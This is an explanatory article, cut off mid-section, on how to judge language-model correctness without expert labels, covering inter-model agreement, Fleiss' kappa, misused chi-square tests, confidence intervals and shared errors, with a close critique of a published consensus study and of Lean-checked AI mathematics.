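# Judging whether language models are correct when expert labels are missing

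## What correctness means and why expert labels are scarce

Evaluating a language model usually means giving it a set of questions and counting how many it answers correctly, which requires someone who can recognize a correct answer. Such people are easy to find for school arithmetic, but for graduate-level statistics, medicine or law they are few and expensive, and many evaluations go ahead without them. Evaluators instead check whether several models give the same answer, put a margin of error around that agreement, or have another model mark the answers.

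*Enhancing Answer Reliability Through Inter-Model Consensus of Large Language Models* (Amiri-Margavi, Jebellat and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment in which a language model wrote each PhD-level statistics question, along with four options and the answer it gave as correct. Three other models then picked an option without seeing that answer. The paper closes by calling for human experts to establish the true answers. Without them, an evaluator running this kind of experiment with 100 questions would have 300 picks from the three models, but the data would not show how many were right.

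*Correctness* means whether an answer is in fact right, regardless of what any person thinks or any model outputs. If the true answer to question 17 is B, then B is correct even when all four models chose C. An *expert label* is a judgement by someone qualified in the subject that an answer is right or wrong. A *reference answer* is an answer written or approved beforehand for marking others, and a set of them is an *answer key*. Labels and keys are evidence of correctness, but either can be mistaken. A statistician might misread question 17, or the key might contain a misprint. In the experiment, the only reference answers came from the models that wrote the questions, so those answers are no more trustworthy than the models.

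Evaluators also need to distinguish reliability from validity, a distinction that *Neither Valid nor Reliable?* (Chehbouni, Haddou et al., 2025) takes from the social sciences. *Reliability* is how far a measurement gives the same result when repeated, and random error reduces it. *Validity* is how far a measurement captures what it is meant to capture, and it is reduced by systematic error, which pushes every result the same way.

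A bathroom scale that always reads 3 kg too high has high reliability but low validity. Repeated weighings won't reveal the error, and neither will a second scale of the same make if the factory set the whole batch 3 kg high. Weighing an object of known weight will, because a 20 kg dumbbell will read 23 kg. Expert labels serve the same purpose in an evaluation. Without them, the error can go unnoticed when three models with the same misconception about p-values repeatedly choose the same wrong option. Chehbouni and colleagues observe that research on language models as graders has mostly tested reliability, for instance whether the marks stay the same after a small change of wording, and has done much less on validity.

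### What can settle an answer

How much an evaluation needs experts depends on how its answers can be checked. For some tasks, a program can check them by recomputing an integral, running code against tests, or verifying a formal proof line by line.

In other cases, an answer key already exists. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* describes a benchmark of 338 very hard mathematics problems. For each problem, the model submits a short Python function that returns its answer, which scores one point or none. Experts wrote and vetted the problems beforehand, but an update in June 2026 still had to address errors in 42% of them.

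Only a qualified reader can judge the answers to the remaining tasks, such as writing a proof in ordinary prose, a treatment plan or an opinion on a contract.

Every answer to the statistics questions is a single letter, so a program could mark them if it had a reliable answer key. Models wrote the only existing key, so for now the questions need a qualified reader as much as a prose proof does. Once a statistician has worked through all hundred questions, a program can mark any number of models' answers without more expert time.

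### What a proof checker leaves to people

Mathematics has an unusually strong mechanical check in Lean, a proof assistant from 2013. A mathematician rewrites a proof as code, and Lean accepts it only if every step follows. This eases what the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) describes as a "trust bottleneck", which arises because no researcher can personally check every result. A very large release of AI-written mathematics shows which part of the work people still have to do.

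On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, reporting progress on 372 problems. It withdrew three the next day because a sign error had broken an argument in one and a construction that the other two depended on, according to Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026). OpenAI also revised 14 others, repairing some proofs and correcting some statements, according to 金融界's *OpenAI因符号错误撤回三篇数学论文，陶哲轩转载“停止与OpenAI合作”倡议* (2026).

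About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians learning Lean. The three withdrawn manuscripts had none. That is encouraging, but three cases are too few to say much about the error rate among the rest.

"Comes with Lean code" is also a weaker property than it sounds. Lean checks that a proof establishes the statement in the code. Whether that statement is the theorem in the paper is a separate matter, and somebody has to read both. The Xena post gives an attempt at Fermat's Last Theorem as an example: for all natural numbers $a$, $b$, $c$ and $n$ with $n \geq 3$,

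$$a^n + b^n \neq c^n.$$

The statement is false because Lean's natural numbers start at 0 and $0^3 + 0^3 = 0^3$, yet it looks right and compiles. Lean would reject any proof of it. The opposite error, a statement that is true but too weak, would be harder to catch. If the code had covered only exponents divisible by 4, a case that Fermat himself could prove, Lean would have accepted a valid proof of much less than the theorem.

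Gaps of this sort are common in the OpenAI release. Of the 290 theorems with Lean code, around 38 have code that doesn't even state the paper's main theorem (OpenAI never said that it did). One manuscript's headline claim is a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, a question in commutative algebra open since 1960, but the main theorem in its Lean file is Corollary 5.4 of the paper, not the conjecture. Xena calls the corollary an impressive result in its own right. A later release has a similar gap on a smaller scale. In December 2026 OpenAI posted six papers on four-dimensional spaces that have the topology of a sphere but a different smooth structure. The papers claim that there are infinitely many such spaces. According to GeekRadar's *OpenAI’s four-dimensional Poincaré claim hinges on one sphere. What did Lean check?* (2026), Lean accepted a proof that one exists, which is enough to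 disprove the smooth Poincaré conjecture in four dimensions.

Reading the statement can itself be a large job. The company Axiom has a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, and the definitions its statement depends on run to about 5,600 lines. When the Xena post was written, its author had not yet met anyone who claimed to have checked the trickiest of these definitions carefully. A mechanical check therefore reduces the expert's task, often enormously, from following a whole proof to comparing two statements, but it does not eliminate the task.

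### Why expert labels are scarce

For most questions, no tool like Lean can check the answer, so an expert has to do all the checking. Few people are qualified, and hard questions take a lot of their time. Epoch AI estimates that a typical FrontierMath problem takes a researcher in the relevant branch of mathematics several hours to solve, and that the hardest take several days. Checking a written solution is often quicker, but an expert who sees only the final answer must redo much of the work.

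*LMR-BENCH* (2025), a benchmark that tests whether AI agents can reproduce the code of published language-model research, reports how much expert time went into preparing to mark the agents' work. Its makers recruited 30 specialists to annotate a sample of 40 papers, and three of them examined each paper independently to make sure the code tests were correct. Each specialist had to meet at least two of three conditions: a doctorate or several publications; recent first-authored papers at leading venues; and experience as a reviewer or similar standing. One paper took about five hours, so a single pass through the sample would take about 200 hours. Scoring a piece of code took about ten minutes.

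Human labels are expensive because they take people's time. *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) studied how papers in natural language processing (NLP), the field that builds and tests language software, describe the people who label their data. Twelve researchers, from master's students to professors, coded 41 papers by hand at an estimated cost of €6,300 in staff time, or roughly €150 a paper. The team then used a language model to code another 1,603 papers for €8,300, about €5 each. This comparison somewhat overstates the savings from using the model, because at least two people read every hand-coded paper and the €6,300 includes time spent settling disagreements. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), from the research institute RAND, found a much wider gap. In several cases, an automated grader matched or beat human graders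 without expertise while using less than a thousandth of the time and money, and experts presumably cost more than those graders.

Model output, meanwhile, is cheap. According to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), OpenAI said in the summer of 2026 that its model had solved ten long-standing problems for under $2,000 each, but nobody knew how much the company had spent on problems the model failed to solve. TechSpot's *OpenAI publishes 722 AI-generated math papers as researchers challenge its closed model* (2026) reported that the company gave its model about 4,000 problems for the October release. Even if a specialist could check one of the resulting manuscripts per working day, which is surely optimistic, checking all 722 would take one person about three years.

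Labels also go out of date, because each one applies to a particular answer. A new model writes new answers, and experts have to read those too unless a program can check them against an answer key. Some questions have no known answer. There was no key for Lech's conjecture when OpenAI's manuscript appeared, and the people able to judge a prose proof of it were probably a small group of algebraists busy with other work.

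### Who does the marking in published evaluations

These costs help explain why researchers have turned to models for marking. Yang, Feldhus and colleagues (2026), in *What Are We Measuring in NLG?*, used language models to extract the evaluation methods from 3,334 papers on text generation, published at four conferences between 2020 and 2025. Before 2023, fewer than 1% of the papers used an LLM judge, a language model that marks answers in place of a person. In 2025, 46% did, while the share with any human evaluation had fallen from 51% to 43%. Papers with an LLM judge were somewhat more likely than others to report human evaluation as well, so the judges have not simply replaced people. But over the whole period, only 254 of the 679 papers with an LLM judge checked it against human judgements.

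"Human evaluation" in these counts includes evaluation by anyone, expert or not. *Illusions of the Gold Standard* (Mei, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) reviews 284 papers from 2024 and 2025 in which people evaluated longer texts. Of these papers, 29% gave no information about the evaluators' background, and 23% did not report how many there were. Among papers that gave a number, the median was three. Half of the papers that described their evaluators had recruited "domain experts", or a little over a third of all 284. If about 43% of text-generation papers use human evaluation, then perhaps one in six or seven reports using expert evaluators. This estimate is rough because it combines two surveys with different samples, and it relies on the papers' own use of the word "expert".

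The word "expert" can be used loosely. *Deep Academic Survey* (2026) presents a system that writes literature reviews, which was evaluated by three "domain experts", two senior doctoral researchers and a research scientist, all with a background in artificial intelligence. They assessed every topic, including nine outside computer science, and were not asked to verify every technical claim. The paper discloses this in an appendix, which many others do not do. The three may well have been good judges of organisation and writing, but under the definition above, their marks on the topics outside computer science are not expert labels.

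Reporting looks better in the survey by Kunilovskaya and colleagues than in Mei's. Of the 2,667 annotation tasks they counted, 86.5% came with some statement of the annotators' expertise. Part of the difference must come from the sample, since they searched for papers that mention human annotation in the title or abstract, and such papers tend to describe it better. They also counted tasks that created datasets, and studies of that kind reported consistently more than studies that evaluate a model's output. But only 18.7% of all the tasks came with any information about how the annotators were trained.

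Expert labels are also scarce in medicine, where a wrong answer can injure someone. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) found 49 healthcare studies that used LLM judges. Thirteen involved no human experts, and the other 36 involved a median of three. Larger panels are possible with money and organisation. The benchmark HealthBench drew on 262 physicians, and MedHELM on 49 clinicians from 14 specialties.

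### What an evaluator can do

Someone who has the hundred statistics questions but no answer key can start by measuring how often the models agree. This takes little effort and doesn't require a statistician, but the models may agree because they share the same errors. The evaluator can also build a statistical model of how often each language model errs and use the pattern of agreement to estimate accuracy. That estimate depends on assumptions about how much the models' mistakes overlap.

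Hired statisticians can judge correctness directly, but at half an hour a question, one of them would need 50 hours for the set, and a second opinion would double that. An automated grader could mark all 300 answers in minutes, but nobody has measured its error rate. The evaluator can also combine the two by having the grader mark everything and statisticians mark a random sample of, say, 60 answers. Comparing their marks on those 60 gives an estimate of how often the grader passes a wrong answer or rejects a right one, which the evaluator can use to correct the total.

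## Measuring agreement between models and its margin of error

Without an answer key, the evaluator of the hundred statistics questions has only three letters per question. The evaluator can use them to compute how often the models agree, how much of that agreement could be due to chance, and how much the result might change with a different hundred questions. Amiri-Margavi and colleagues computed all three and published enough figures for a reader to repeat most of the calculations.

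In their early experiment, GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Flash and LLaMA 3 (the 70-billion-parameter version) took turns writing questions for the other three to answer. Newer models replaced all four long ago, so the percentages below don't describe models that an evaluator would use today. The statistical methods are still standard and still easy to misread.

For each question, the team randomly drew a topic and subtopic from a list (survival analysis and censoring, for example) and put them in the writer's prompt. The answering models worked separately and justified each letter they chose. The paper gives the total as 100 questions in its methods section but as 100 per writer in its results section. The second figure must be right, because with 25 questions per writer, 86% would not be a whole number of questions. *Collective Reasoning Among LLMs* (Mousavi Davoudi, Shafiee Fard and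 Amiri-Margavi, 2025) later used the same procedure and four models for probability questions, again with roughly 100 per writer.

### Majority votes and the question-writer's answer

The simplest summary of three answers is a majority vote. If $n_{ik}$ is the number of answering models that picked letter $k$ on question $i$, the consensus answer is the letter with the most votes:

$$A_i^{\text{cons}} = \arg\max_{k \in \{A,B,C,D\}} n_{ik}$$

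The consensus is the most popular answer among the models. If three models pick B, B and C, the consensus is B, whether or not B is correct. If they pick three different letters, there is no consensus.

A majority among three models is weak evidence, because three models guessing at random would produce one on 62.5% of four-option questions. They would lack a majority only if all three chose different answers. They would be unanimous on only 6.25% of questions, so the unanimity rate is more informative.

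| Question-writer | All three agree | At least two agree | Majority matches the writer | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 86% | 100% | 92% | 0.72 |
| GPT-4 | 82% | 98% | 90% | 0.43 |
| Gemini | 70% | 98% | 88% | 0.28 |
| LLaMA | 65% | 92% | 77% | 0.56 |

Each row shows how three of the models answered questions written by the fourth. The paper wrongly attributes the high kappa in Claude's row to Claude's consistency with the other models, since Claude answered none of those questions. The rows are also hard to compare because both the questions and the group of models answering them change from row to row. For example, GPT-4, Claude and Gemini answered LLaMA's questions, while GPT-4, Gemini and LLaMA answered Claude's.

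Amiri-Margavi and colleagues read high agreement as a sign that a model writes clear, well-structured questions. Clarity may contribute, but easy questions or questions built around a popular misconception would also produce high agreement. The ranking also changes between subjects. Gemini's questions ranked third for unanimity in statistics but first in probability, where they reached 74.0% against 73.1% for Claude's. The companion paper's abstract names Claude and Gemini as the writers of the clearer questions, but its conclusion names Claude and GPT-4.

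The table's fourth column holds what both papers call "reliability", which differs from reliability as defined earlier because it involves no repeated measurement. The score for a question is

$$R_i = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } A_i^{\text{cons}} = A_i^{\text{writer}} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

and its average shows how often the majority picked the same letter as the model that wrote the question. It ranged from 77% for LLaMA's questions to 92% for Claude's. Nobody had verified the writers' answers, so a match means only that at least three of the four models gave the same letter.

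A mismatch is more informative than a match because, if each question has exactly one right option, either the majority or the writer must be wrong. In the statistics experiment, the majority contradicted the writer on 41 questions: 8 of Claude's, 8 of GPT-4's, 10 of Gemini's and 15 of LLaMA's. The data don't show which was wrong. LLaMA's low score could mean that its questions confused three good answerers, or that the answerers were right and LLaMA had the wrong answers to its own questions, in which case the "reliability" of the consensus would have fallen because the consensus was correct.

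### Fleiss' kappa and the chance of agreeing

Models can agree without reading the question. If three models each picked B at random nine times out of ten, any two of them would agree on more than 80% of questions. *Kappa* measures agreement after subtracting what would be expected by chance. Cohen's kappa is for two raters, and Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to several. *Measuring agreement among several raters* (Moons and Vandervieren, 2025) derives Fleiss' kappa in steps that are easy to follow with three models.

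The first step is to count agreeing pairs. Three models form three pairs, and the share of them that agree on question $i$ is

$$P_i = \frac{\sum_k n_{ik}(n_{ik}-1)}{3 \times 2}$$

The agreement on a question is 1 if the three models are unanimous, 1/3 if they split two to one, and 0 if all three differ. The observed agreement $P_o$ is the average over all questions. For GPT-4's questions, 82% were unanimous and 16% split two to one, so $P_o = 0.82 + 0.16/3 = 0.873$. For LLaMA's questions, $P_o = 0.65 + 0.27/3 = 0.74$.

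The second step is to estimate how often two models would agree by chance. Let $p_k$ be the share of all 300 picks that went to letter $k$. Two independent picks both land on that letter with probability $p_k^2$, so the expected agreement is

$$P_e = p_A^2 + p_B^2 + p_C^2 + p_D^2$$

Kappa is then the agreement achieved above chance, as a fraction of the most that was possible above chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{P_o - P_e}{1 - P_e}$$

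It equals 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance, and it can be negative.

The published kappas contain an odd reversal. GPT-4's questions had far more unanimous answers than LLaMA's, 82% against 65%, but a lower kappa, 0.43 against 0.56. The paper labels both "moderate agreement" and does not discuss the difference. Since it reports $\kappa$ and the percentages that give $P_o$, rearranging the formula recovers the chance agreement:

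$$P_e = \frac{P_o - \kappa}{1 - \kappa}$$

The agreement expected by chance is $(0.873 - 0.4275)/(1 - 0.4275) \approx 0.78$ for GPT-4's questions and $(0.74 - 0.5572)/(1 - 0.5572) \approx 0.41$ for LLaMA's. Agreement on GPT-4's questions could therefore exceed chance by at most 0.22, and it did so by 0.095, or 43% of the maximum. Agreement on LLaMA's questions exceeded chance by 0.33 out of a possible 0.59, or 56%.

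$P_e$ depends only on how often the models pick each letter. If they pick all four equally often, it is 0.25. For it to reach 0.78, they must pick one letter about 88% of the time. A value of 0.41 could arise if they picked one letter 60% of the time and the others about 13% each. If the models had used the letters equally often, the same observed agreement would have given kappas of 0.83 for GPT-4's questions and 0.65 for LLaMA's, with no reversal.

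This dependence on category frequencies is an old problem. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* (Kowalska, Holz and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which two veterinary eye specialists judged from the left eyes of 60 dogs whether each dog was fit for breeding. They agreed on 53 dogs, or 88%, with 52 judged "yes" and one "no". The agreement expected by chance was 0.86, so kappa was 0.18. When the researchers rearranged the data so that the agreements split into 27 "yes" and 26 "no", with the same seven disagreements, kappa rose to 0.77. *Comparing Agreement Indices to Assess Inter-Observer Reliability* found a similar effect among three people scoring animal welfare, with low values of Fleiss' kappa despite high raw agreement.

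The low kappa for the dogs is still a useful warning, because agreement was 94% on the "yes" cases but only 22% on the "no" cases, which are the dogs the examination is meant to find. *Statistically Significant Results On Biases and Errors of LLMs* (2025) reports a similar case with language models. Three models labelled the same material, and in one category nearly every label was "false". The models agreed often, but their kappa was very low because they disagreed about which items were the exceptions.

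Unlike a category such as "not fit for breeding", a letter on a multiple-choice question only marks a place in a list. If most of the right answers are at B, three expert statisticians would also pick B most of the time, and a few disagreements would lower their kappa more than if the right answers were spread evenly across the letters. The letter frequencies alone don't show whether three models pick B because it is usually right or because they choose it whenever they are unsure.

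Models that write multiple-choice questions favour certain positions for the right answer. In *Do Large Language Models Plan Answer Positions?* (2026), Tang, Duan and Cai had ten language models write questions on school subjects and news articles. LLaMA models tended to put the right answer at A and Gemini models at B or C, and nearly all the models underused D. In *Is This Collection Worth My LLM's Time?* (2025), GPT-4o put the right answer at B or C around 80% of the time. Even this skew is much milder than the one implied for GPT-4's statistics questions. If the 80% were split evenly between B and C, and the rest evenly between A and D, chance agreement would be only 0.34.

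An evaluator can remove most of the problem by shuffling the options. The GPT-4o experiment rotated the right answer through all four positions and asked the models each question four times. A method that needs fewer queries is to give each answering model its own random order and compare the chosen options by content. Two models that both favour the second option when unsure will then no longer agree for that reason alone. Chance agreement falls to about 0.25 however the question writer ordered the options, and kappa becomes a simple rescaling of $P_o$.

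Reporting the raw percentage of agreement as well helps when shuffling is impossible. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) does this because its labels are heavily skewed. Verbal grades such as "moderate" or "substantial" add little, since their cut-offs are somewhat arbitrary, as Kowalska and colleagues put it.

### The chi-square test

Amiri-Margavi and colleagues also used a chi-square test to find out whether the agreement could have arisen by chance. Such a test yields a *p-value*, the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if a stated assumption, the null hypothesis, is true. Their formula is

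$$\chi^2 = \sum_{k} \frac{(O_k - E_k)^2}{E_k}$$

where $O_k$ is how often letter $k$ occurs among all the picks and $E_k$ is how often it would occur if all letters were equally common. With 100 questions and three answering models, $E_k = 75$.

The sum uses only the total for each letter and ignores which picks belong to the same question. It therefore tests whether the models used the four letters equally often, not whether they agreed. Suppose A, B, C and D are each the right answer to 25 of 100 questions, and all three models answer every question correctly. Each letter then occurs 75 times, so $\chi^2$ is 0 and the p-value is 1, even though agreement is perfect and kappa is 1.

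The test can also indicate consensus where there is none. Three models could ignore the questions and pick at random, each choosing B 40% of the time and each other letter 20%. They would agree exactly as often as chance predicts given that preference. If their 300 picks follow those shares, $\chi^2$ is 36 and the p-value is below one in ten million. Under the paper's interpretation, that would be overwhelming evidence of meaningful consensus. Tang and colleagues used a chi-square test for a suitable purpose, to show that models place right answers unevenly among the letters.

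In the companion paper, the misreading affects a conclusion. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues took the p-value for LLaMA's probability questions, 0.057, as a sign of weaker agreement because it was above their threshold of 0.01. But this p-value indicates that the models used the four letters about equally often, as they should on a well-made test. It is not evidence of low agreement, although agreement on those questions was low, with only 41% answered unanimously.

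Because kappa's chance term and the chi-square statistic both come from the letter shares, each can serve as a check on the other. For 300 picks,

$$\chi^2 = 1200\left(P_e - \tfrac{1}{4}\right)$$

The kappa reported for GPT-4's questions implies a chance agreement of 0.78, and so a chi-square of about 634, which would give a p-value with more than 130 zeros after the decimal point. The paper instead reports a p-value of 0.00546, which corresponds to a chi-square of about 12.7 and a chance agreement of 0.26. The reported kappa and p-value therefore can't both be right. Rounding can't explain the gap, because percentages of 100 questions are exact.

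The other three rows have the same problem:

| Question-writer | Reported p-value | Chi-square from the p-value | Chi-square from kappa | Reported kappa | Kappa from the p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | $4.29 \times 10^{-46}$ | 214 | 506 | 0.72 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4 | 0.00546 | 12.7 | 634 | 0.43 | 0.83 |
| Gemini | $4.29 \times 10^{-26}$ | 121 | 555 | 0.28 | 0.68 |
| LLaMA | $1.67 \times 10^{-10}$ | 48 | 195 | 0.56 | 0.63 |

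If the p-values are right, the kappas should be those in the last column, which are in the same order as the unanimity rates. The reversal between GPT-4 and LLaMA would then be a calculation error rather than a real difference between the models. A calculation error seems more likely, since it doesn't require 88% of the picks to be the same letter, but the p-values could also be wrong. Two of them begin with the same three digits, though that may be a coincidence. The team posted its data online, so counting the letters there would settle the question. The companion paper has a similar mismatch, where the kappa for LLaMA's questions implies a chi-square of roughly 180 but the p-value implies one of about 7.5.

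The calculation overstates the evidence even as a test of letter use, because it treats the 300 picks as independent. Three models answering the same question mostly give the same letter, so the data are closer to 100 independent observations than to 300. Correcting for this would raise the p-value for GPT-4's questions from 0.005 to roughly 0.2, which is not statistically significant.

A test of agreement has to account for which question each answer belongs to. One way is to shuffle each model's answers among the questions, count how often the shuffled answers agree, and repeat this several thousand times. Shuffling preserves how often each model chose each letter but removes any connection between its answers and the questions. If the real agreement exceeds nearly all the shuffled results, chance is a poor explanation. The test is easy to pass, however. Any three models with some knowledge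 of statistics would pass it, and so would three that had learned the same errors.

### Confidence intervals by bootstrap and by hand

Another hundred questions from the same writer would have given a somewhat different unanimity rate. A *confidence interval* expresses this variation as a range, computed from a sample by a method that produces a range containing the true value in a stated share of samples, usually 95%.

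Amiri-Margavi and colleagues calculated their intervals by *bootstrap*, a method that imitates drawing new samples by resampling the original one. For Claude's questions, the original sample is a list of 100 marks, with 86 1s (unanimous) and 14 0s. A computer draws 100 marks at random from this list, returning each before drawing the next, so some questions appear more than once and others not at all. The share of 1s in the new list might be 0.83 or 0.89. After many repetitions, the computer sorts the shares and discards the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining shares range from 0.80 to 0.93, which is the interval for Claude's questions.

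A pocket calculator gives nearly the same result. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, a guide to statistics for model evaluations from the AI company Anthropic, regards bootstrapping as unnecessary for a simple average over many questions. The usual formula for the *standard error*, which is the typical distance between a sample's average and the true one, is enough. For marks of 0 and 1 with average $\bar{s}$ over $n$ questions,

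$$\text{SE} = \sqrt{\frac{\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})}{n}}, \qquad \text{95\% interval} = \bar{s} \pm 1.96 \times \text{SE}$$

With $\bar{s} = 0.86$ and $n = 100$, the standard error is $\sqrt{0.86 \times 0.14/100} = 0.035$, and the interval is $0.86 \pm 0.068$, or about 0.79 to 0.93. The same calculation reproduces the other three published intervals to within about 0.01 at each end.

The calculation does not reproduce the intervals in the companion paper. GPT-4's unanimity rate on the probability questions was 64.7%, so its interval should run from about 0.55 to 0.74. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues report 0.63 to 0.80, which is centred seven points too high. Either the rate or the interval is wrong, or they refer to different things. A reader can make this check in a minute without access to the data.

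Because the formula works so well for the first paper, it also shows that the paper's intervals depend only on the unanimity rate and the number of questions, neither of which depends on which answers are right. If a statistician later marked Claude's 86 unanimous answers, the interval would be 0.80 to 0.93 whether all of them were correct or only 40. The interval estimates how often these three models would agree on further questions of the kind that Claude writes from these prompts. It does not estimate accuracy or extend to statistics questions from other sources, such as a university's exams.

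The interval's width also adds no information beyond the agreement rate and the number of questions. The paper treats Claude's narrow interval as a sign of "high reliability and minimal variability", and the wider intervals for Gemini's and LLaMA's questions as signs of inconsistency. But all four sets have 100 questions, so the widths differ only because $\bar{s}(1-\bar{s})$ is largest when the rate $\bar{s}$ is 50% and shrinks towards either end. If three models were unanimous on only 14% of the questions, the interval would be 0.07 to 0.21, exactly as narrow as the one for Claude's questions, where the rate is 86%.

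The paper also uses a rule that overlapping intervals suggest no significant difference. This rule is too strict. The intervals for GPT-4's questions (0.75 to 0.90) and Gemini's (0.60 to 0.78) overlap, but the appropriate calculation is an interval for the difference itself. Miller gives its standard error for two separate sets of questions as

$$\text{SE}_{\text{difference}} = \sqrt{\text{SE}_1^2 + \text{SE}_2^2}$$

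which here is 0.060. The difference of 12 points therefore has an interval from just above 0 to about 24 points. It narrowly passes the usual 5% test, although the rule about overlap would dismiss it.

### Related questions and repeated runs

All these formulas assume that each question is a separate draw. Often it isn't, and the intervals are then too narrow. For example, a dog's two eyes are usually in similar condition, so examining both eyes of 60 dogs provides less information than examining one eye of each of 120 dogs. Kowalska and colleagues warn that ignoring such pairs makes results look more precise than they are.

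Reading-comprehension tests have the same structure, because several questions refer to one passage and a model that misunderstands the passage may miss them all. Miller recommends a *clustered* standard error, which adds a term for every pair of questions in the same group, or cluster:

$$\text{SE}_{\text{clustered}}^2 = \text{SE}^2 + \frac{2}{n^2}\sum_{\text{pairs}} d_i d_j$$

Here $d_i$ is the mark on question $i$ minus the average mark, and the sum runs over all pairs of questions that share a cluster. If two questions in a cluster both score above average or both below, the product $d_i d_j$ is positive and the standard error grows. If questions in the same cluster are unrelated, the products roughly cancel and the formula gives the ordinary standard error.

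Correcting for clustering can greatly increase the standard error. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, Miller found a clustered standard error of 1.34 points, about three times the 0.44 given by the ordinary formula. The 9,622 questions therefore gave only about as much precision as 1,000 independent ones. On MGSM, which has 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages, the standard error nearly doubled. On RACE-H, another reading test, it grew by only a tenth. Because the increase varies this much, it has to be computed for each test.

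The statistics questions are clustered too. The team's list contains 39 subtopics, and each writer produced 100 questions, so many questions share a subtopic. A model asked several times for a hard question on Gibbs sampling may well repeat nearly the same one. In the worst case, where all questions on a subtopic are alike, the 100 questions would count as at most 39 independent ones, and the interval for Claude's questions would widen from 0.79–0.93 to about 0.75–0.97. The correct width is probably between these two, but it can't be determined from the published figures.

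Language models usually choose their words with some randomness, controlled by a setting called temperature, so the same question can get a different answer the next time. According to *evalci* (2026), which describes a software library for these calculations, one model's scores on two runs can differ by more than the reported gap between two models. Running the evaluation several times is therefore a good idea, but counting each run as new questions makes the margin of error look smaller than it is.

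Suppose the evaluator puts Claude's hundred questions to the three answering models five times and finds 430 unanimous results out of 500. Entering $n = 500$ in the formula gives an interval of 0.83 to 0.89, less than half as wide as before. But there are still only a hundred questions, and if each of them gave the same result every time, the four extra runs added no information. Miller advises averaging the runs for each question and then computing the standard error across the hundred averages.

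Repeating runs this way still helps, but only up to a point. In an example from Miller, where question difficulty is spread evenly from impossible to trivial, a second run reduces the variance (the square of the standard error) by a third, and four runs halve it. No number of runs can reduce it by more than two-thirds, because the rest comes from the choice of questions. Turning the temperature down to remove the randomness is a poor substitute because it changes the behaviour under study, and in one of Miller's examples it triples the part of the variance that repetition can't reduce. Rotating the answer options, as described above, requires the same care, since the four versions of a question form one cluster.

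### Sampling error and systematic error

An evaluator who corrects for clusters and repeated runs has a valid confidence interval for the unanimity rate. The interval accounts for *sampling error*, which arises because the evaluator happened to draw these questions and not others, and which shrinks as the number of questions grows. Using the unanimity rate to estimate accuracy adds *systematic error*, which no interval of this kind includes. This is the gap between the two that would remain even with unlimited questions, like the error of a bathroom scale that is always off by 3 kg.

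Let $u$ be the true unanimity rate and $a$ the true accuracy of the majority answer. If the evaluator reports the observed unanimity rate as the accuracy, the average squared error of that report is

$$\underbrace{(u-a)^2}_{\text{systematic}} + \underbrace{\frac{u(1-u)}{n}}_{\text{sampling}}$$

The first term does not contain $n$. Suppose that $u$ is 86% and $a$ is 80%. The typical error, which is the square root of the sum, is 6.9 percentage points with 100 questions and 6.0 with 10,000. The error falls by less than one point with a hundred times as many questions because nearly all the remaining error is systematic.

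Adding questions changes the interval much more than the error. With 100 questions, the interval runs from 0.79 to 0.93 and contains the true accuracy of 0.80. With 10,000, it runs from 0.853 to 0.867 and no longer does. The extra questions have narrowed the interval around the wrong value, so a reader who takes it for a margin of error on accuracy will become more confident and wrongly rule out the true accuracy. An evaluator can easily end up with such an interval because models can write and answer 10,000 questions without human help.

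Agreement could also understate accuracy. If on many questions two models are right and the third is wrong, the majority answer will be correct more often than the models are unanimous. The sign and size of $u - a$ depend on how much the models' mistakes overlap. Researchers have measured this overlap on questions with known answers, but it can't be determined from the three letters per question alone.

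Repeating the measurement doesn't reveal systematic error. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested language models that compare two answers and pick the better one. Two of the models had repeat reliability of at least 0.95 but still showed a strong bias towards answers in one position. A margin of error can include systematic error only if the evaluator has some measurement of it, for instance from having experts mark a sample of the same answers.

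Amiri-Margavi and colleagues acknowledge this limit. They call for human experts and note that the models may share training data, and so may agree because they learned the same mistakes. Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues also ask for expert evaluation, and for research into how agreement between models can reinforce systematic errors.

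## Testing whether agreement goes with correctness

An evaluator can test how closely agreement tracks correctness on questions that already have a trusted answer key. Without consulting the key, the evaluator asks the models the questions and records where they agree, then uses the key to count how many of the agreed answers are right.

If 90% of the agreed answers are right, agreement helps the evaluator identify correct answers only if the remaining answers are right less often. The number of agreed answers also matters, because if agreement covers only one question in ten, experts still have to judge the other nine.

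### Independent errors and shared errors

The case for voting assumes that models make mistakes *independently*, so that a miss by one model makes a miss by another no more likely. Suppose three models are each right 80% of the time. The majority is right if all three are right or exactly two are:

$$0.8^3 + 3 \times 0.8^2 \times 0.2 = 0.512 + 0.384 = 0.896$$

The vote is right 89.6% of the time, which roughly halves the error rate. Unanimity would be stronger evidence. All three models would be wrong on only 0.8% of questions, and if their wrong picks were spread evenly over three wrong options, they would all choose the same one in a ninth of those cases, so about 99.8% of the unanimous answers would be right.

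If the three models instead miss the same 20% of questions and choose the same wrong options, the vote is right 80% of the time, the same as each model alone. But an evaluator without an answer key would probably trust this panel more than the independent one, because it is unanimous on every question, while the independent panel is unanimous on only about half.

Real models fall somewhere between. For two models with error rates $p_1$ and $p_2$, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, use a standard formula for how often both are wrong:

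$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}$$

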